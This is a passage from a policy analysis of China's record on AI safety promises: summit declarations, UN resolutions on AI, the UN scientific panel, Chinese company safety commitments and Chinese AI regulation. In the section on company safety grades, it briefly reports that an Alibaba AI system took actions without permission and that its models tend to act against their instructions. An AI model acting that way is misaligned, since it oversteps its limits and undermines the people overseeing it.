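China has also set up a body for AI safety at home. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, writes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the government-supported AI Safety and Development Network is equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. If so, it is China's most substantial step in line with the research clause. But the comparison is Fu's own, and a network sounds looser than the British institute, which the government created so that it could test models itself. The Bletchley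 declaration also didn't include a request for countries to found such bodies, so it is hard to tell whether it influenced China's decision to create the network.

In October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, also in England, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio convened it with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The meeting's joint statement went much further than the governments did at Bletchley, calling for compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits, and the shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines. The meeting shows that Chinese scientists were ready for more demanding terms than their government endorsed, but Beijing can't claim it as follow-through on Bletchley because it came first.

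China has kept its promise to go on talking. It sent a vice premier to Paris, a much more senior figure than Wu, and endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. Fu Ying also spoke at a side event in Paris, in a session with Bengio on the science of AI safety, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Because talking demanded little of China and gave it a platform, this is weak evidence about how it would treat a promise that was hard to keep.

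### The Paris statement

The Paris summit was less about safety than Bletchley from the start. The French organisers called it the AI Action Summit, and its closing text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025). An opening note in the version Digital Watch reproduces limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so it does not cover China's military programmes.

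The participants "affirmed" six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- sustainability
- stronger international cooperation

The verbs in the rest of the Paris statement are mostly "recognize", "underline" and "take notes". Its firmest promise about future work on risk is to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. This was an easy promise for Beijing because China already regulated online content heavily. The participants also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, both of which the UN's Global Digital Compact had already outlined in 2024.

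In the Paris statement, safety appears as one adjective in the second priority, as one item in a "global reflection" that also covers gender equality and intellectual property, and in a short paragraph that commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The statement doesn't mention frontier models, loss of control, biological weapons or catastrophic harm. The Bletchley countries resolved to support research on frontier safety, but the Paris participants only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, including the companies' Seoul commitments.

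The statement also describes some projects, the largest of which is a platform for public interest AI, meant to share data, computing power and technical help. The platform's nine founding countries are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. China endorsed the statement, which welcomes the platform, but is not a founder.

Parts of the Paris statement suited Beijing well. Wu had asked at Bletchley for support for open models and a greater role for developing countries, and the statement favours both. Its warning against market concentration applies most naturally to American companies. It also includes the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the forthcoming events that the participants "look forward to". It is not publicly known whether Chinese diplomats asked for any of this, but China would have had less reason to hesitate than at Bletchley,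 where the text concentrated on risks.

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative. In his speech he said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He cited Xi's 2023 initiative and invited the world's developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua reports no new commitment in the speech.

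### Why the United States and Britain declined

The British prime minister's office said on the day that Britain had not signed because the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Officials complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. They denied that Britain was following the United States.

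Five months later the British government gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance's speech fits those reports. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

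If the British explanation is sincere, one of the governments most active in AI safety thought the statement too vague to endorse, which supports the view that endorsing it required little of China. The Trump administration, by contrast, seems to have disliked even a vague text because of what it implied about regulation. China did not share that objection, so its endorsement shows some comfort with the language of inclusion and international governance. It does not show that China would accept limits on its own companies, because the statement contains none.

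### The New Delhi declaration

China, the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers had expected to publish it on Friday, but it came out late on Saturday 21 February, Fortune (2026) reported. By then 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

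The text requires almost nothing of the countries that endorsed it. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The endorsing countries "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects that others can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. A section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of industry-led measures, and points to a shared library of tools and benchmarks that countries can adapt but do not have to use.

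A government could endorse all of this without changing anything it does, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it this time. We can therefore infer very little from China's endorsement beyond its wish to be included. The theme of sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries also matches what Chinese delegates had been saying since Bletchley.

### Can an endorsement on the day be early?

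Hardly any state that faced the same choice acted later than China. The countries at Bletchley had agreed the text before the summit opened, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). The organisers therefore chose the date of 1 November, which doesn't show how quickly Beijing decided. If China really was still considering withdrawal two days earlier, it may have been among the last to decide.

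China endorsed the Bletchley declaration on the same day as the other 27 countries at the summit, and they are the fair comparison for judging whether it was early. Someone who believes the pattern claim might point out that 165 of the UN's 193 members did not endorse the declaration at Bletchley. But Britain chose the guests and did not invite most of those 165, so their absence doesn't show whether they were willing to endorse it.

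Paris allows a slightly better test, because some governments declined to endorse the statement. China is on both lists of endorsers, which differ slightly. The Law Gazette counts 60 national governments, while the list Digital Watch reproduces has 57 countries once a repeated entry for Estonia is removed, alongside bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face. The Council of the European Union had completed its approval five days before the summit closed, so governments saw the text in advance here too. China made a real choice in Paris, but only between endorsing and declining, and it endorsed the statement at the same time as the other governments that did so.

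Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi text after the summit, as New Zealand had done with the Bletchley text. China endorsed both texts at the start, but so did 85 other countries in the case of New Delhi.

China's conduct at the three summits is therefore better described as signing when little is required of it than as signing early. The dates would look the same whether its government was eager for easy credit or simply went along with the other guests. Refusals are more informative, and China did stay out of the government texts from Seoul in May 2024, which were not legally binding, like those from Bletchley and Paris.

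## What do the two UN resolutions of 2024 say, and what did China gain from them?

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, and neither binds governments. Resolution 78/265, led by the US, covers the safety of AI and its use in economic development. Resolution 78/311, led by China, is almost entirely about helping poorer countries build and use AI. China gained American support for a text about its priorities. It also gained a sentence it could quote against American limits on investment, but it did not get those limits removed.

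### How the General Assembly adopts a resolution

Any UN member can propose a General Assembly resolution. The member's diplomats usually negotiate the wording with other delegations before the UN publishes the draft with the names of its sponsors. Other states can add their names until the Assembly acts on the draft.

The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March 2024 and lists 55 sponsors, not including China. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, presented it to the Assembly ten days later. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting, a UN official read out the states that had since joined as sponsors, including China. No state objected to the text, so the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

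A resolution is adopted without a vote when no government objects strongly enough to ask for one, so some of the 193 members may still disagree with parts of it. Governments can use their speeches to say how they interpret the text. Thomas-Greenfield said that the United States understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. Mexico also wanted to explain its position, but the president ruled that its request had come too late.

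Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only recommend action to governments on a subject like this, but it can run the UN's own affairs, for example by creating an expert panel or requesting a report from the secretary-general. A request to UN officials in these resolutions therefore carries more weight than a request to a government.

The list of sponsors also helps to show whether China joined early. Without repeats, the record lists 123 sponsors including the United States, so AP's figure of 123 besides the United States is one too high. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) says China joined "at the last minute". But Defense One (2024) counted about 97 co-sponsors, including China, shortly before the vote, so roughly 26 states must have joined later than China did. China was not among the 55 original sponsors, and 70 UN members never co-sponsored.

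### What each resolution asks of governments

| | US-led resolution 78/265 | China-led resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Main subject | Safe AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Human rights | Governments should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected", with no call to stop using any system |
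| Safety | Testing before release, incident reporting, risk management, labels on AI content | General references to risk |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Business environment | Recognises a need for collaboration to promote a non-discriminatory one | Calls on the international community to provide and promote one |
| Report from the secretary-general | None requested | One, on the challenges developing countries face |

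The American resolution, which China co-sponsored, contains the firmest line in either text. It calls on all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Unlike most of the other requests to governments, this one isn't qualified by a phrase such as "where appropriate".

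In principle that limit is substantive, though it isn't legally binding. Chinese police use AI widely for surveillance, and a strict reading would cover some of those systems. But each government decides for itself which systems violate the limit, and the resolution assigns nobody to check. China also hasn't ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects privacy, so it can argue that less of human rights law applies to it.

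The Chinese resolution covers rights more briefly than the American one. Its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI copies much of the American definition word for word, including "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". But it omits "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" appears nowhere in the resolution. China's drafters may have cut the phrase because the resolution was about aid rather than regulation, but they kept plenty of other general language.

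The American text is far more detailed on safety than the Chinese one. It lists 17 measures, including finding and reducing risks before a system is released, letting users and outsiders report faults, and protecting systems physically. Governments can adopt these "in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so they can choose which ones to apply. The text doesn't mention loss of human control or catastrophic harm, the dangers the Bletchley countries had named four months earlier. The Chinese text mentions minimising risks and weighing them when governments expand the use of open-source AI, but it doesn't call for testing models.

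The Chinese resolution mostly doesn't demand more help for poor countries than the American one did. The American resolution "calls upon" states to assist developing countries, including by urgently mobilising technology transfer, technical assistance and money. The Chinese resolution "encourages" more financing and technical assistance, which is a weaker verb in UN drafting. It adds detail on the kinds of help, such as joint laboratories, training courses and centres for building skills. It addresses this request to developed countries in particular, and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". China counts itself as a developing country and falls into the second group, but the text doesn't specify what share of the help it should provide.

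### The negotiations

Thomas-Greenfield had been working since December 2023 to secure China's support for the American text, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The United States took comments from about 120 countries, and a US official told Defense One that those countries had made "thousands" of suggestions. Developing countries asked for language on the threat to jobs and on the basic infrastructure, such as electricity and broadband, that people need to use AI. The final text has a clause on labour markets and another on digital connectivity, but it doesn't mention electricity.

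Axios called China's co-sponsorship a rare diplomatic victory for the United States. Neither Axios nor Bloomberg reports which changes, if any, China asked for in return. China had some bargaining power, since any member can break a consensus by calling for a vote, but the Assembly would almost certainly have passed the resolution even if China had done so.

China's draft, which the UN General Assembly published on 25 June, listed 28 sponsors, including Syria, Iran, Cuba, Indonesia, Egypt and Nigeria. Only four of the 28 (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had been original sponsors of the American text. Six days later, more than 140 countries had joined, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States was not an original sponsor but added its name later, as China had done with the American resolution.

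Each government described the other's resolution politely and in a way that suited itself. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, with the American one "more general" and China's about capacity-building. He also thanked the United States for its "positive role". Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the Chinese resolution had been negotiated to further the approach the United States set out in March.

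Evans had a point, because the Chinese text reaffirms the American resolution by name and repeats its central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy". That phrase came from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*. Fu also had a point, because China used the American vocabulary to shift the discussion from how governments should control AI to who has access to it.

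### The sentence about business

China's clearest gain in wording was on trade. The American resolution had recognised a need for more collaboration among governments, companies and researchers to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's July text, reuses the phrase with a stronger verb. It "calls upon the international community to provide and promote" such an environment across the whole life of an AI system.

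On the day of the vote, Fu used the sentence against the United States, which had just co-sponsored the resolution. The US Treasury had proposed a rule on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that China firmly opposed these "sanctions", that they didn't foster an inclusive business environment, and that Washington should lift them.

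This embarrassed Washington a little but didn't change American policy. The Treasury's final rule, issued that October, took effect in January 2025. American diplomats could support the phrase because it contains nothing about security exceptions and has no legal force. Bloomberg judged the whole Chinese resolution "largely symbolic", while the South China Morning Post called it a diplomatic win for Beijing. Both seem right insofar as the win was over wording.

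### From Xi's initiative to the 2025 action plan

China had been working towards such a text since Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Besides the points on testing and human control, the initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that developing countries need a larger voice, and that an international AI body should be discussed within the UN. It also opposes using "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for American sanctions, to disrupt the supply of AI technology.

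*UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, says the UN resolution embodies the core principles of Xi's initiative. That is true of the passages on equal opportunity and developing countries. The initiative's attack on sanctions appears only in a much milder form. The resolution notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, without specifying whose actions or what kind. China had to give up its sharpest language to get 140 sponsors, including the United States.

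After the vote, China built a programme around the resolution. In September 2024 it hosted a high-level UN meeting on AI capacity-building with Zambia, recorded in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the meeting to announce a capacity-building plan that included ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends, an informal group of UN delegations that promotes a cause, and they have chaired it together.

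China's promise of ten courses matters for the claimed pattern because it includes a number and a date, which its summit endorsements lack. China held workshops for foreign officials in Shanghai in September 2024 and in Beijing in May 2025. These count as follow-through because the resolution had encouraged this kind of training, but they are modest evidence. China has trained officials from developing countries for decades, a seminar costs little, and the number of courses doesn't show whether any attendees went on to build or regulate anything.

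China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan covers computing power, data, open-source software, energy use, standards and safety. In it, China backs the UN as the main forum and, on safety, favours risk assessment and controls that vary with the level of risk. Most of the plan describes what countries should do together, with no budgets or deadlines, so it is closer to Xi's initiative than to the plan for ten courses. China proposed WAICO at the same conference.

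### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The next UN resolution on AI governance had more practical effect, but it was not a Chinese initiative. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Global Digital Compact had outlined. The General Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

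The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research, which can describe a danger without telling governments what to do about it. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two chairs write a summary, so governments do not negotiate an agreement line by line. Neither body deals with military AI.

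China took part mainly through the Group of 77 and China, the alliance of developing countries at the UN. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq spoke for the group. Iraq's delegate stressed sovereignty, equity and the full inclusion of developing countries, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. The account includes no separate Chinese statement. Resolution 79/325 covers Chinese themes such as skills gaps and open-source models, but most of the Group of 77 cares about these too, so their inclusion is not a good measure of China's own influence.

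The appointment of the panel on 12 February 2026 divided China and the United States more clearly than anything in 2024 had. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Particle News' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over US Objection* lists two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, on a panel chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Two is the maximum for any country, so China has no more seats than the United States, which voted against the panel.

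The UN formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel's 40 experts had written the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

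Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, spoke about access to AI. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) quotes no response from him to the panel's warning, partly because his theme was AI divides. He wanted the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance, and he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That remark was probably aimed at Washington. It also fits the commercial interest of a country whose companies sell cheap AI models to the developing world.

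The Dialogue could become more demanding. Its next session is due in New York in 2027, and its chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. If those talks turn to safety rules for advanced models, China's position on them will be better evidence of its intentions than its support for two bodies that can only discuss and advise.

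### Is leading a resolution as cheap as endorsing one?

Leading resolution 78/311 took China more work than endorsing the Paris statement, which French diplomats had organised and China only had to approve. For the resolution, China had to write a draft, negotiate it with governments that distrusted its motives, and find sponsors in every region. It also had to accept wording it would probably not have chosen on its own, such as the references to human rights, intellectual property, and technology transfer only on agreed terms.

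China took on those burdens to win support, but the pattern claim is about what a text requires of China afterwards. The resolution required little, since China didn't have to restrict a company, change a law or spend any particular sum. China would probably have gone on offering AI training abroad without it. Being the author even made the resolution less demanding in one respect, because China could choose a subject on which it had something to offer and nothing to give up.

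Leadership does raise expectations of a government. Jia called China an "advocate, promoter, and pioneer" of AI capacity-building, and countries that take this seriously may expect computing power and long-term funding as well as seminars. If China disappoints them, it could lose some of the goodwill that the resolution earned. But no UN body is responsible for checking whether China delivers what it promised. The report that resolution 78/311 requested from the secretary-general covers the difficulties of developing countries, not how well the countries that offered help have provided it.

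## What have Chinese AI companies promised, and does Chinese law make them keep it?

Chinese AI companies have made two sets of voluntary safety promises, one international and one domestic. Chinese law already required much of what they promised about content, data and cybersecurity, but it doesn't require what they promised about catastrophic risks. Only three Chinese companies have promised to stop developing a model if they can't make it safe enough. None of them has published the plan in which it was supposed to say when it would stop.

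A company's promise doesn't commit the Chinese government, so these texts are only indirect evidence about the pattern claim. But a research institute under a government ministry organised the domestic set of promises, so they are a fair guide to what the government was happy for its companies to promise.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each company promised to:

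- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if it can't keep the risks below them

The companies also promised that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a safety framework, a document that sets out these thresholds and procedures.

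The promise not to develop or deploy a model is a substantive limit, stricter than anything governments endorsed at Bletchley or Paris, but it is easy to get around. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models are covered. The published framework matters because outsiders can object to lax thresholds only if they can read them.

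Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to join at the summit. The UK government publicized its participation, announcing that companies "including from China and the UAE" had accepted the promise not to develop or deploy.

Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies in the lead-up to the summit, and that these companies' absence didn't necessarily mean they lacked interest. Singer doesn't report why they stayed out. One possible reason is that they were waiting for a domestic version, since Singer notes that ideas about governance gain lasting legitimacy in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. Companies that heard about the commitments late may also have had too little time to consult officials.

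MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. They signed only days before the deadline for publishing a framework. The UK government's page shows no additions after that date. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

### The AIIA commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the state-owned operator China Mobile. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the only Chinese companies in the Seoul group, also signed. Moonshot AI, whose reasoning model Singer describes as a competitor to OpenAI's at the time, was not among the 17 and has not joined the Seoul commitments.

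The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, and one of the ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. The table pairs each commitment with the closest promise in the Seoul text.

| AIIA commitment | What companies promise | Nearest Seoul promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
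| I. Organisation | Name a leader for AI safety, create a team, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take precautions with open-source releases | Assign roles and resources, and manage risks throughout a model's life | Seoul requires thresholds and a plan for what happens when a model crosses them |
| II. Testing | Have experts attack models to find faults ("red-teaming") before each release or update | Red-team for "severe and novel threats", internally and externally | The AIIA text puts reliability in fields such as health care and finance first, and mentions no outside testers |
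| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it | None on training data | The Seoul text instead covers theft of unreleased models |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks, and prepare for emergencies | Invest in cybersecurity, and encourage outsiders to report faults | The AIIA text is more detailed on emergencies |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework, and share more with governments in confidence | The AIIA text requires no particular document and sets no deadline |
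| VI. Research | Study the risks of frontier uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Give priority to research on societal risks | Little |

Singer thinks the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese drafters directly, because the two texts are very similar and have identical wording in places. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models. The open-source promise matters because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others let anyone download some of their models, and a company can't recall a model once people have copied it. But it commits companies only to "appropriate safety measures", and each company can decide what is appropriate.

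Most importantly, the commitments don't specify a point at which a company would stop. A careful company could treat the "risk baselines" in Commitment I as thresholds, but the text doesn't require it to publish them or to do anything in particular when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

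The AIIA text also never mentions catastrophic harm. The testing that Commitment II calls for would cover a hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but it would cover a model's ability to help design a pathogen only if the company chose to look for it.

### A second round, or a plan of work?

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners released a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Fu Ying has compared to other countries' AI safety institutes.

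The first five commitments are almost unchanged, and a new seventh covers international cooperation, shared best practice and public education about AI. In the sixth, companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent this in high-risk situations, which brings the text closer to the focus on severe misuse in Seoul. But the drafters also removed a phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the 2024 version's closest reference to loss of control.

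AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the text as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. A critic of the article replies that no company had signed the text yet because it was the alliance's plan for future work. The critic adds that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original commitments, which they had signed seven months earlier.

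Each side is partly right. The text is a set of first-person promises labelled a "code of conduct", which is unusual for a work plan. But CAICT published it without a list of signatories, so the text is not evidence that DeepSeek refused to sign. In its announcement, CAICT also said the next step was to put the framework into practice with "the signing companies" through disclosure and testing, which fits the critic's account better.

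The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company ratings from an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gives a third interpretation of the document. It treats the July 2025 text as an update and counts DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as signatories because they signed in 2024. DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore poor evidence that it has backed away from its promises.

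The disclosures are better evidence that companies are keeping their commitments than another signature would be, since a company has to describe something it has done, but they are still the companies' own accounts. Testing by CAICT would be a stronger check if CAICT published each company's results, although it also runs the alliance's secretariat and has an interest in the commitments looking successful.

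### What the companies have done

None of the three Chinese companies in the Seoul group has published a safety framework, while 12 of the other 17 signatories have, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zhipu had almost nine months to meet the deadline, and it had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest ratings. This is the clearest failure by Chinese companies to keep an AI promise, because the promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether the document exists.

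The institute's panel of seven experts, one of whom is Yi Zeng, graded nine companies. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

| Company | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | Published safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | Yes | No | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba (cloud division) | No | Yes | No | D- | F | C- |
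| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | F | F | D- |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Yes | No | Not graded | – | – |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Yes | No | Not graded | – | – |

Zhipu received a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. The panel found it more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. It was also the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No other leader of the nine companies signed. Zhang's signature doesn't bind Zhipu, but it makes a lack of concern about the risks a less likely reason for the missing framework.

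Alibaba's grade did not change. The panel praised the company for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions, and for having safety staff in both the team that builds its Qwen models and its security department. Reviewers thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its AI systems took actions without permission. Commitments I and V call for these kinds of practices.

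DeepSeek's grade fell from a D to an F. The panel listed no progress by the company, which did not answer the survey. DeepSeek also did badly on standard safety tests, while Alibaba did better than reviewers had expected.

These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. All three companies failed on risk assessment, but the AIIA commitments only require companies to test their models, not to publish the results, so an F doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The institute warns that comparison is hard because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese ones tend to follow government standards, sometimes before they take effect. One reviewer called the commitments that the Chinese companies had signed "generic". The grades also don't cover most of the 17 signatories, including Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

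In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the kind of framework these companies lack, a detailed process for managing frontier risks, and then used it to analyse Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the work brought Chinese testing closer to British and American practice, and that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. The laboratory isn't one of the 17 signatories, so its work doesn't fulfil their promises. But the work suggests that a Chinese company could publish its own framework without upsetting Beijing, and that the company would have a domestic example to copy.

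### The rules that bind

The main binding rules on chatbots and similar products are the interim measures on generative AI of July 2023. They apply to services for the public in China. Together with related rules, they require a company to do roughly the following, by the Future of Life Institute's account:

- assess the safety of the service before launch
- register its algorithms with the authorities
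- keep records of where its training data came from
- make the service refuse certain requests
- remove illegal output, adjust the model if necessary, and report the incident to the authorities

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover. Regulators can also suspend its service, remove its app from stores or revoke its licence, and serious cases can lead to prison.

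A technical standard sets out what companies should test for. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but regulators refer to it when deciding whether a service meets the binding rules, so the Future of Life Institute regards it as compulsory in practice.

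The 31 risks listed in the standard's 2024 predecessor give a good idea of the regulators' concerns. They fall under five headings: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions they should not answer. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon could still pass all of these tests.

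Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's hidden data. It amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI for the first time, but the new article mainly commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, and gives companies few specific duties. Rules on AI that imitates human companions followed in 2026. China Briefing describes a "regulatory chain" that began with rules on recommendation algorithms and grew with each new kind of product.

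Regulators do enforce these rules. Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, summarises the first phase of a 2026 campaign against unregistered models, weak safety filters, poisoned data and missing labels. Officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products and about 26,000 accounts, and took down nine open-source datasets.

Several of the companies that signed the AIIA commitments took safety measures during the regulator's campaign. DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies in the data it collects for training, as Commitment III requires. MiniMax identified and blocked users who were trying to write viruses and phishing software, Alibaba improved its keyword filters, and Zhipu built a model to review images and other media as well as text. Huawei started checking whether the AI services in its app store were registered and labelled. These steps could count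 as keeping the voluntary commitments, but the campaign targeted the same problems, so the companies more likely acted because of the law.

The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks. The city of Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its rules don't apply to Zhipu, based in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba, based in Zhejiang province. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers of large models, but its detailed testing clause covers only cyberattacks. Compliance with the standard would be voluntary.

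The 2023 measures also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Regulators can therefore use the measures to keep a dangerous chatbot off the market, but not to stop a company from training the underlying model or using it internally. China would need a different kind of law to enforce the Seoul promise not to develop such a model.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

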